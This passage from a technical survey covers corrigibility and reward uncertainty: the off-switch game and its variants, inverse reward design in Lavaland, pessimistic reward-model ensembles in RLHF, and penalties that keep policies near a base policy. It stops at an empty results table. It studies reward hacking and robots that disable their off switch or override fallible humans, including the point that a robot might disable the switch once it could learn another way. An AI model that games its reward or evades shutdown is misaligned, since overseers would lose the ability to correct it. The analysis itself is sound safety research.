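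Ramachandran and Amir proved this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) for an agent that has inferred a distribution over reward functions from an expert's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended it to CIRL games that end with the robot working alone (their Theorem 2). They use the mean of $\theta$, which gives the mean reward when the reward is linear in $\theta$, as it was for paperclips and staples. If a paperclip were instead worth $\theta^2$, its mean value under a uniform belief would be 1/3, but substituting the mean of $\theta$ would give 1/4.

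Uncertainty alone does not prevent reward hacking. Suppose the racing boat is 60% sure that its designers want points and not just a finished race, and its mean reward function values a power-up at 1.2 and the finish at 30. Circling then returns 12, which is still more than heading for the line returns, so the boat circles, just as it would if it were certain that power-ups were worth 1.2. The 40% chance that circling is worthless only lowers the value the boat assigns to a power-up.

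There are two ways out, one for each assumption in the proof. An agent that is averse to risk does not maximise the plain average, so it may avoid a plan that is worthless under one plausible objective. The other way out is further information. If the agent will see evidence about $\theta$ and respond to it, its visit counts vary with $\theta$, and the expected return gains a second term:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \bar{R}(s,a)\, \bar{F}^\pi(s,a) + \sum_{s,a} \mathrm{Cov}_\theta\big(R(s,a;\theta),\, F^\pi(s,a;\theta)\big)$$

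Here $\bar{F}^\pi$ is the average visit count. The covariance is positive when the agent takes an action more often under the objectives that value it. Rohin Shah made the same point informally in a comment on michaelcohen's post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, arguing that uncertainty about the utility function matters only while there is still something to learn about it.

### The off-switch game

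*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the value of further information in a single decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is $U$. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off, for a payoff of 0; or defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

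| Robot's choice | Payoff if the person would allow the action | Payoff if the person would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Defer | $U$ | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's aim is to maximise value for the person. Let $q(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$. The robot's incentive to defer, $\Delta$, is the expected payoff of deferring minus that of the better alternative:

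$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[q(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\} = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[-(1-q(U))\,U],\ \mathbb{E}[q(U)\,U]\big\}$$

The first term in the final bracket compares deferring with acting. It equals the harm the person prevents minus the benefit the person blocks. The second term compares deferring with switching off.

Suppose the person never makes a mistake, so $q(U)$ is 1 when $U$ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The person then blocks only harmful actions and allows only harmless ones, so neither term can be negative. Deferring to such a person is therefore never worse than the alternatives, which is the first part of the paper's Theorem 1. The second part is that deferring is strictly better if the robot gives some probability, however small, both to $U$ being positive and to $U$ being negative.

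*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and he thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it outright is worth 10 on average. If he asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob's range is −10 to 90 instead, he is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, and asking is worth only 0.5 more than booking outright (40.5 compared with 40).

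The result depends on the person's choice being related to $U$. Suppose instead that lightning controls the switch, and the action goes ahead with a fixed probability $p$ whatever its value. Deferring is then worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which lies between 0 and $\mathbb{E}[U]$, so it can at best tie with the better of switching off and acting, for instance when $p$ is 1. The same holds if the robot's designer models the person as a random part of the environment, with a fixed chance of pressing the switch. An earlier approach by Soares and colleagues adjusted the agent's utility function instead of making it uncertain, and at best produced an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

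### Deferring and learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare Theorem 1 to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value. Neth gives the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose an agent would choose action $f^*$ now but can first observe some evidence $e$. Whatever it observes, the best action afterwards is at least as good as $f^*$, because $f^*$ is still available. Averaging over the possible evidence gives

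$$\sum_e P(e)\, \max_f \mathbb{E}[f \mid e] \;\geq\; \max_f \mathbb{E}[f]$$

In the off-switch game, a person who makes no mistakes reveals whether $U$ is positive or negative, and then does exactly what the robot would have done if it had known this.

Neth doubts that real AI agents will meet the conditions of Good's theorem. The agent must maximise expected utility, and agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes refuse free information because it might mislead them. Risk aversion and learning, the two ways to avoid the mean-reward theorem's conclusion, can therefore conflict. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow that it might update wrongly, and in some situations it should then decline to learn. Neth argues that nobody has shown such situations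 to be rare, though he does not estimate how common they are.

His other objection is that a robot that learns Alice's answer can still choose what to do, while a robot that defers must accept her choice. This difference doesn't matter if Alice is always right. If she sometimes answers wrongly, or the robot sometimes mishears her, Good's theorem still gives the robot a reason to learn her answer, but the robot may have no reason to defer to it.

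### How much error deference can survive

Take an action that is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. Deferring to a faultless person yields 0.8, because the person stops every harmful action. Now suppose the person errs with probability $\varepsilon$, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring yields

$$0.8(1-\varepsilon) - 0.4\varepsilon = 0.8 - 1.2\varepsilon$$

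which exceeds 0.4 only when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/3. If the robot's probability that the action is good rises to 0.99, acting yields 0.97 and deferring yields $0.99 - 1.01\varepsilon$. The person must then err less than about 2% of the time.

More generally, let the action be worth $g$ with probability $p$ and $-l$ otherwise, and suppose that acting beats doing nothing. Deferring is better than acting when

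$$\varepsilon < \frac{(1-p)\,l}{p\,g + (1-p)\,l}$$

The error rate at which a robot should stop deferring to a person depends on the size of the possible harm as well as on the robot's confidence. A robot that is 99% sure an action is good, but assigns a 1% chance to its being worth −50, should defer to someone who is wrong nearly a third of the time.

| Probability the action is good | Value if good | Value if bad | Acting | Deferring, no errors | Deferring wins below an error rate of |
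|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | −2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 1 | −2 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2.0% |
| 0.99 | 1 | −50 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 34% |
| 0.90 (Neth's hotel) | 45 on average | −5 on average | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

A robot is sometimes right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. But $p$, $g$, $l$ and $\varepsilon$ are all the robot's own estimates, so a robot with a bad prior does the same calculation and overrides people who are right. Neth points out that designers turned to uncertain objectives because they could not specify a reward function correctly, and that specifying a prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard. The details of the prior matter a great deal when the person can make mistakes, whereas with a faultless person any prior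 that allows for both good and bad values leads to deference.

### People who err mostly on small matters

A fixed error rate is unkind to people, who are more likely to notice a disaster than a slight disadvantage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also analyse a person whose mistakes become rarer as more is at stake:

$$q(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta U}}$$

This is the human model from the previous section applied to two options, one worth $U$ and one worth 0, with a larger $\beta$ again meaning a more reliable person. (The off-switch paper uses $\beta$ for the inverse, so there a larger $\beta$ means more noise.) If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then by Theorem 2 of the paper

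$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[q'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

where $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and $q'$ is the slope of $q$. The proof rests on an identity for normal distributions, $\mathbb{E}[U q(U)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[q(U)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[q'(U)]$. The second term of $\Delta$ is the loss the robot would expect if the overruling were as random as lightning. The first term is the gain from the person's tendency to allow better actions more often, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

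When $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the person overrules the robot about 30% of the time and $\Delta$ is about −0.13, so the robot should act without asking. If the person is more reliable, with $\beta = 5$, $\Delta$ rises to about 0.07. If $\beta$ stays at 1 but the robot is less certain, with $\sigma = 2$, $\Delta$ rises to about 0.21. In both cases the robot should defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether designers should make robots very uncertain, using a version of the game where the robot first receives a noisy reading of what the person wants. They varied how much uncertainty the robot kept after the reading. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer, but it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. When it was more uncertain than that, it made worse use of what it knew. The loss grew when the robot had more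 actions to choose from, because it also had to decide which one to propose.

### Blocked benefits and missed harms

The normal distribution and the formula for $q$ are convenient but arbitrary. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) uses neither. It models a fallible person as a rational player who has the true utility function with some probability and its negative otherwise. Because the person has only two options, choosing the wrong one is the same as minimising utility, so the model covers any mistake they can make.

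The robot's decision then depends on five numbers. One is the probability $p_+$ that the action is good, which also fixes the probability $p_- = 1 - p_+$ that it is bad. Two more are the action's average value when it is good, $e_+$, and when it is bad, $e_-$, which is negative. The last two are the probabilities $r_+$ and $r_-$ that the person chooses correctly in each case. The expected value of deferring is

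$$p_+ r_+ e_+ + p_- (1 - r_-)\, e_-$$

(The theorem as printed has $r_-$ in place of $1 - r_-$, but its proof has the correct term.) Acting yields $p_+ e_+ + p_- e_-$, so deferring beats acting when

$$p_- r_- |e_-| > p_+ (1 - r_+)\, e_+$$

The left side is the expected harm the person prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit the person blocks by mistake. In the example with values of +1 and −2 and $p_+ = 0.8$, suppose the person never blocks a good action but misses half of the bad ones. Deferring is then worth 0.6, compared with 0.4 for acting. Deferring beats acting whenever the person allows every good action and catches at least some bad ones, so the robot has an incentive to avoid oversight only if the person blocks some good actions. For example, if the person catches every bad action but also blocks more than half of the good ones, the robot does better by acting.

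The five numbers are sufficient only if the person's error rate, among good actions and among bad ones, does not depend on how much is at stake. Wängberg and colleagues therefore claim too much when they present their result as holding for any belief and any pattern of human error. Suppose good actions are equally often worth 1 and 9, and the person blocks half of the small ones and none of the large ones. The person is right 75% of the time and the average value is 5, so by the formula, deferring is worth 3.75 per good action, but it is actually worth 4.75. The formula undervalues deference when people make their mistakes mostly on small matters.

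### When the robot has learned from comparisons

In both versions of the game, the robot starts with a belief about $U$. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) objects that the robot in Wängberg and colleagues' model never learns the person's preferences. In the paper's version, the person first sends the robot comparisons between options. The robot infers a distribution over utility functions from these and proposes a new option to replace the status quo. It can then implement the proposal, do nothing, or let the person decide.

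The results agree with those of the original game. If the person is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the person makes random errors, a robot that is certain of the person's utility function never does best by deferring, and an uncertain robot does best by deferring only when its uncertainty is large enough to outweigh the errors. Benavoli and colleagues also add a penalty for communication. A robot that is certain then never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, because asking incurs the penalty and cannot change the decision.

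Benavoli and colleagues checked the results in 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a utility function at random and gave the robot 30 noisy comparisons based on it. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three methods of approximating the full distribution, which required different amounts of computation, produced similar decisions. They conclude that even a rough account of uncertainty is much better than none, and that designers should not rely on models that give only point predictions. The comparisons came from a simulated person, and the robot was given the type of error that person made, so the experiment does not test what happens when the robot's model of human error is wrong.

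### What the off-switch game assumes

The game assumes that the robot already aims to maximise value for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a robot is a difficult open problem. The game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant to $U$. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where each side may have private information, the robot sometimes avoids shutdown even when it is assisting a perfectly rational person.

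Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify a further limitation of their model, in which the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision about the switch. If the robot could learn about $U$ in some other way, it might disable the switch, collect that information and then decide for itself. The robot would then defer only until it had learned enough without the person.

### Corrigible assistance in one round

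In the off-switch game, the person can veto the robot's action but cannot use the veto to show which of several other things they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac set a stricter standard, calling a robot corrigible if the person can convey and achieve any of the possible goals, whatever the robot believed at the start. In their block-building example, a robot that expects expert behaviour is not corrigible when it assigns the right shape a prior probability below one third.

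The proposed remedy was a robot that expects the human to anticipate how its simpler counterpart reasons. This robot and a human who plays the matching strategy form an optimal pair if two conditions hold. First, no human action can be best for more than one goal. Second, after the human signals the goal, the pair must still be able to reach the return they would have had if the robot had known the goal all along. A fully rational human's first action then identifies the goal with certainty, and the strategies are optimal because no pair can do better than one with full information. An algorithm can check both conditions in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

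These conditions exclude many ordinary tasks. Since no two goals can share a signal, the human needs at least as many actions as there are goals. The office-supplies game has only three opening moves but a continuous range of objectives, so it doesn't meet this requirement. It also fails the second condition, because a human who values both items about equally has to give up a little reward to show it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the cases where signals only narrow down the goal or exchanges take several rounds.

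The proof also relies heavily on the human's rationality. In the block game with a prior below one third, if the simpler robot always chooses its best action, the human's move cannot change what it builds. A human who anticipated this would have no reason to prefer either move, whether they wanted the L or the other shape. The calculation breaks this tie by assuming that the simpler robot occasionally chooses a worse action, which gives the side block a slight advantage for a human who wants the other shape. A perfectly rational human acts on any advantage. But as the simpler robot becomes more reliable, the advantage shrinks exponentially, and the $\beta$ that the assisting robot assumes for the human must grow exponentially to keep the signal clear.

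A simple error rate brings back the trade-off from the off-switch game. Suppose the human sends the wrong signal with probability $\varepsilon$, and the robot knows this. If it began with belief $b$ in the other shape, a side block raises that belief to

$$\frac{b(1-\varepsilon)}{b(1-\varepsilon) + (1-b)\,\varepsilon}$$

This exceeds one half only when $\varepsilon$ is less than $b$. A robot that starts out 99% sure of the L will therefore follow the human's signal only if it expects fewer than 1% of signals to be wrong.

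## Reading the given reward as evidence and planning cautiously

In the previous section's games, a person signalled the true objective by pressing a switch or placing a block. A designer also signals it by writing a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

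In their example, an engineer named Alice has a robot that must reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet only lawns and dirt paths, so her reward function favours short routes and prefers dirt to grass. Later the robot comes across lava, which Alice gave no penalty because she never thought of it. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through. A robot that knows which terrain she had in mind can infer that the missing penalty is not evidence that lava is safe.

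### How likely a reward function is

Each trajectory $\xi$, or path through the environment, has a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Its reward is the weighted sum $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. The true weights $w^*$ take the place of $\theta$, and Alice's weights $\tilde{w}$ define the proxy reward.

Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average features of a robot that pursues $\tilde{w}$ in the training environment $\tilde{M}$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it produces good behaviour in that environment, as measured by the true objective:

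$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde{\phi}\big)}{\tilde{Z}(w^*)}$$

This is the earlier human model with a new kind of action, writing a reward function, and $\beta$ again sets how reliable the person is. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}\big)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

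Suppose the training map offers a short route over grass and a longer one on dirt. If Alice dislikes grass, the dirt route is worth 2 more to her than the grass route. If she doesn't mind grass, the short route is worth 1 more. With $\beta = 1$ and a choice between penalising grass and ignoring it, she penalises grass with probability 0.88 if she dislikes it and 0.27 if she doesn't mind it. A robot that starts with even odds and sees a grass penalty in her reward becomes 77% sure that she dislikes grass. The training map has no lava, so a reward with a heavy lava penalty and a reward without one lead to the same routes there. Alice is therefore equally likely to write either, whatever she thinks of lava, and the robot's belief about lava stays at its prior.

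Hadfield-Menell argues in his thesis that reward functions are worth writing even if robots treat them only as evidence. Nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints by working its motors directly, but an engineer can write a reward for where the arm should be. If the robot treats that reward as evidence, the engineer has to get the incentives right for only one environment, whereas a reward that the robot takes literally has to be right everywhere.

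### The normalising constant

The constant $\tilde{Z}(w)$ makes the probabilities of all the reward functions that Alice might have written add up to 1:

$$\tilde{Z}(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}(w')\big)\, dw'$$

where $\tilde{\phi}(w')$ is the average behaviour that the alternative reward $w'$ would have produced. In many applications of Bayes' rule, a constant like this is the same for every hypothesis and cancels out. Here it depends on $w$, so the robot needs a new value for each candidate objective. Each value is an integral over every possible reward function, and finding a single point of the integrand means solving a planning problem.

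Without the constant, the inference would fail, because an objective that gave every trajectory an extra 100 points would look like an excellent explanation of Alice's reward, even though it would explain any other reward equally well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the role of the alternatives to how people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

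The paper tries two approximations. The first draws a finite set of reward functions at random, solves the planning problem once for each, and replaces the integral with a sum over the results. The estimate improved when the sum also included the behaviour that is best for the candidate $w$. According to Hadfield-Menell, this probably helped because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and this behaviour supplies that term.

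The second approximation sums over trajectories instead of reward functions:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp\big(w^\top \phi(\xi)\big)\, d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

The robot ends up with the same belief that a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning would reach after $\beta$ demonstrations with average features $\tilde{\phi}$. It works out how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's reward, then treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it $\beta$ times. The more it trusts her as a designer, the larger $\beta$ is.

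### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared a robot that took the proxy reward literally with robots that inferred a distribution over true rewards, using one of the two approximations, and then planned for the worst case. They measured the fraction of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

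In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. Another version modelled reward hacking with two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agreed during training, but at test time the first registered lava as target and the second registered it as grass. The proxy reward used only the first sensor, so a literal robot would head for nearby lava to collect the target reward. The inferring robot took into account that a reward based on the second sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so it went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

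The harder versions replaced the indicators with 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a normal distribution that depended on the cell's terrain. The designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but had forgotten that lava might exist. In one version, a linear regression on 1,000 examples turned the raw numbers into a reward. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the classifier's output.

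The inferring robots entered lava less often than the literal robot in both simple versions, and the results with raw numbers were much the same. The paper shows the rates only as bars, on an axis marked up to 0.4 for the simple versions and 0.8 for the harder ones. Every method did worse with the classifier, which labelled each cell separately and so had a good chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target. The inference also became harder because the robot had to find weights that explained the designer's behaviour through the classifier's non-linear output, and to estimate how uncertain those weights were.

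These results show that the method can detect terrain the designer forgot, even without a feature for it. They do not measure how much useful work the robot gave up, because a robot that never moved would also have avoided the lava. No human designers took part, and in the simple versions the researchers drew the proxy rewards at random.

### Planning for the worst case

Inferring a distribution over rewards would not have kept the robot out of the lava if it had then maximised the average, since that amounts to being certain of the mean reward function. The Lavaland robot instead draws a sample of weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$ from its belief and looks for the trajectory whose lowest reward under any of them is highest:

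$$\max_\xi \, \min_i \; w_i^\top \phi(\xi)$$

The minimum of a finite sample tends to fall at a low percentile of the distribution rather than at its lowest value. Hadfield-Menell relates this to value-at-risk, which investors use to measure the loss they would exceed only rarely.

A more cautious version takes the minimum separately at every step, so a different $w_i$ can supply the worst case for each cell. This version was substantially more robust in preliminary tests. Suppose a map has four unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled reward independently has a 50% chance of penalising each one. With ten samples, the probability that every terrain is penalised by at least one sample is 99.6%. The probability that at least one sample penalises all four is 48%, and the trajectory-wide version needs such a sample to count all four penalties against a route that crosses every terrain.

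A worst-case planner's choice can change when a constant is subtracted from a feature everywhere, even though this changes nobody's preferences. Suppose a robot can cross a strange patch of ground, which has a feature value of 1, or go round it, which has a value of 0. Two sampled rewards give that feature weights of 3 and −1. Crossing is then worth 3 or −1 and going round is worth 0, so the worst-case planner goes round. If we subtract 1 from the feature everywhere, crossing is worth 0 and going round is worth −3 or 1, so the planner crosses. A robot that maximised the average reward would cross in both cases, by a margin of 1.

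The sampled rewards need a common zero before anyone can compare their lowest values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore subtract a reference value $c_i$ from the reward under each $w_i$, and they tried three choices of it:

| Reference value | What the robot tends to do when very uncertain |
|---|---|
| Reward of the starting state | Stay where it is |
| Reward of the average behaviour in training | Imitate its training behaviour |
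| A measure of the total reward available under $w_i$ | Choose a path that compares well with the alternatives under every $w_i$ |

The second choice worked best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so a familiar kind of route was usually still available. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation, so the designer still has to decide how the robot should act when it is uncertain.

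A cautious robot also avoids good things that it has never seen. The paper gives the example of a giant pot of gold. Suppose an unfamiliar object could be worth anything from −50 to 100, and a familiar route is worth 10. A worst-case planner takes the familiar route, even if the object is gold. The paper suggests follow-up questions to the designer as the likely remedy.

*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) describes an older, less timid rule, which chooses the option whose maximum regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an option's value and that of the best option under the user's actual utility function. It compares options under one utility function at a time, so adding a constant to that function doesn't change it. In the example of the strange ground, the maximum regret is 1 for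 crossing and 3 for going round, so the rule crosses however the feature is coded. With the unfamiliar object, the maximum regret is 60 for approaching it and 90 for leaving it, so the rule approaches it. But it would also approach lava if the robot had the same beliefs about lava, because a decision rule affects how cautious the robot is without giving it any information about which unfamiliar things are good.

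### Averages depend on scale

Adding a constant to one of the possible reward functions doesn't change which choice has the highest average reward, but rescaling one of them can. In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) points out that decisions based on averaging a user's expected utility over a distribution of possible utility functions are sensitive to exactly how each function is represented.

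Suppose a baking robot is 60% sure that Alice prefers apple pie to cherry and 40% sure of the reverse. If the preferred pie is worth 1 and the other 0 in both cases, apple has an average value of 0.6 and cherry 0.4, so the robot bakes apple. If the values under the second hypothesis are doubled, cherry's average value rises to 0.8 and the robot bakes cherry. Yet the doubled function describes the same preferences as the original, including preferences between gambles, because in decision theory multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change its meaning.

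Watching Alice does not reveal the scale of her rewards. The human model depends on $\beta$ and $Q$ only through their product, so a person who cares twice as much about everything behaves exactly like one who is twice as reliable. A designer can fix the scale by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0 under every hypothesis, but this assumes that the difference between best and worst is equally important whichever hypothesis is true. Boutilier starts from the axioms of decision theory to work out when averaging over hypotheses gives sensible decisions. The scale problem also affects minimax regret and worst-case planning, since both compare amounts of reward across hypotheses.

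### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models also infer rewards from human evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for diverging from the original model. The reward model can be accurate on the kinds of answers people compared but badly wrong on the unusual answers that further training produces.

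Researchers cannot compute an exact belief over all possible reward models, so they often train several and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In 2023 Coste and colleagues proposed combining the scores of such an ensemble by averaging them, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average. They found that the last two rules, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions the same year, but noted that an ensemble's members can fail in the same way.

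Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may replace the ensemble's distribution of scores $p(r)$ with a worse one, but pays a price for moving away from it. The worst the adversary can do is to reduce the reward to

$$\tilde{r} = -\eta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\eta}\big]$$

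where $\eta$ sets the price. (The paper writes $\beta$ for this number.) When $\eta$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and $\tilde{r}$ is the mean. As $\eta$ approaches zero, it becomes the lowest score in the ensemble. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/2\eta$, which is the variance penalty.

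Suppose eight members of an ensemble give a suspicious answer a score of 5 and two give it −5, while all ten give a plain answer a score of 2. With $\eta = 2$, the rules treat the two answers as follows.

| Rule | Suspicious answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Lowest score | −5.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean minus a quarter of the variance | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| Exact formula | −1.8 | 2.0 |

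Only the mean favours the suspicious answer. The variance penalty is close to the exact formula here, but with $\eta = 0.5$ it gives −14.8, far below the lowest score any member assigned. A normal distribution poorly describes scores that fall into two groups, and the error grows with the penalty.

The same mathematics can make a system reckless. Hahami and colleagues show that a common way of treating reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference leads to the formula with both signs reversed, $\eta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\eta}]$, which is never below the mean reward. In the example, this formula raises the suspicious answer's score to about 4.6. Uncertainty therefore lowers the effective reward only if the designer chooses a pessimistic rule.

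The formula is only as good as the distribution it uses. With five ensemble members, the relative error in the estimated variance is about 71%. Ordinary training also discards confidence, because it gives a preference held with 51% confidence the same label as one held with 99% confidence. Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping the confidence levels and training on them.

### From ensembles to discounted rewards

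Recent methods build the uncertainty into training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates it with ensembles or by prompting a language model, and uses the estimate in policy optimisation. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies worst-case planning to direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model itself on the comparisons, and the change in each answer's probability from its starting value implies a reward. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt reveal only differences in reward, so each trained model's implicit reward has an arbitrary zero. The paper's method therefore subtracts an average from each implicit reward before taking the minimum, which solves the Lavaland robot's reference-point problem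 in a new setting.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines two sources of uncertainty, which are disagreement among several networks that estimate each action's long-run value and disagreement among the annotators who rate the action. A filter gives less weight to rewards where either is high. In a comparison with nine other algorithms, the method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% on grid worlds. Singha also tested it on simulated walking and hopping robots. With noise of 10% to 30% in the annotations, its safety violations stayed near zero, while those of the other algorithms rose almost in proportion to the noise.

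These tests used three simulated annotators, and none of the tasks involved a language model. Singha proves that the learning process converges to a single solution, but convergence does not guarantee that the solution is what people want. For that, the method explicitly assumes that the expected error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement. This assumption fails when everybody agrees on a wrong score.

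Discounting also depends on an unstated reference point. Multiplying uncertain rewards by one half would turn 10 into 5, which is cautious, but it would also turn −10 into −5, which makes an uncertain harm look more acceptable.

### When agreement proves nothing

Suppose the score from member $i$ of an ensemble is

$$r_i = R + s + u_i$$

where $R$ is the true reward, $s$ is an error that all members share and $u_i$ is an error of that member alone. The variance across members depends only on the $u_i$. If every reward model overrates long answers by 3 points and the individual errors are small, the members will agree closely on a score that is 3 points too high. Taking the lowest score won't help, because that score contains $s$ too. More members won't help either. If the errors are independent of one another, the expected squared error of the average over $K$ members is

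$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{K}$$

and only the second part shrinks as $K$ grows.

Ensemble members are likely to share errors when they learn from the same comparisons, since they all learn any bias in the annotators' choices, or when they start from the same pretrained network. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles whose members come from different pretraining runs are more robust to optimisation than ensembles whose members differ only in the last stage of training. The paper also describes a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving used an ensemble's disagreement to choose which examples people should label next. This worked no better than choosing at random. Disagreement was only weakly related to actual error, and Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the similarity of members built from one language model.

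In Lavaland, the sampled rewards disagree about lava because the training environment provides no evidence about it, so its weight varies across the samples as widely as the prior allows. Neural networks in an ensemble are not guaranteed to disagree when evidence is missing. They may all extrapolate from familiar answers to strange ones in the same direction, and their agreement then comes from their common origin rather than from evidence. An ensemble can catch errors on which its members differ, but detecting a shared error requires an outside check, such as new human judgements of the highest-scoring answers.

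### Staying close to a trusted policy

One alternative does without a distribution over rewards. It keeps the agent near a base policy whose behaviour people already accept, on the grounds that the proxy is most reliable there. Laidlaw and colleagues, who define reward hacking as a fall below the base policy, prove a guarantee for this approach. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and let $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}$ and $\sigma_R$ be their standard deviations. With returns expressed as an average per step, any policy that visits only states and actions the base policy also visits satisfies

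$$\frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_R} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi) - J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's visits to states and actions have moved from those of the base policy. Part of the true reward rises and falls with the proxy. The rest is uncorrelated with the proxy under the base policy, so optimising the proxy guarantees nothing about it. This uncorrelated part can fall far only if the agent shifts many of its visits, and the square root term accounts for that risk.

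With a correlation of 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation at $\chi^2 = 1$ must raise the true reward by at least half a standard deviation. If the same gain requires $\chi^2 = 4$, the bound falls to −0.25 standard deviations and no longer rules out reward hacking.

Developers who use RLHF already penalise distance from a starting model, but they measure it with the KL divergence instead of $\chi^2$, and they compare the probabilities of actions instead of visits. Laidlaw and colleagues object to both choices. Suppose the base policy does something 0.1% of the time and a new policy does it 10% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.37, whereas $\chi^2$ is about 9.8, so a penalty based on $\chi^2$ discourages rare behaviour much more strongly. Comparing actions can also miss a slow drift. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each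 step looked similar to the base policy action by action, but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

The experiments used the same five settings in which optimising the proxy alone had caused a collapse. The table shows the true reward for each method at its best penalty strength.

| Setting | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
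|---|---|---|---|---|
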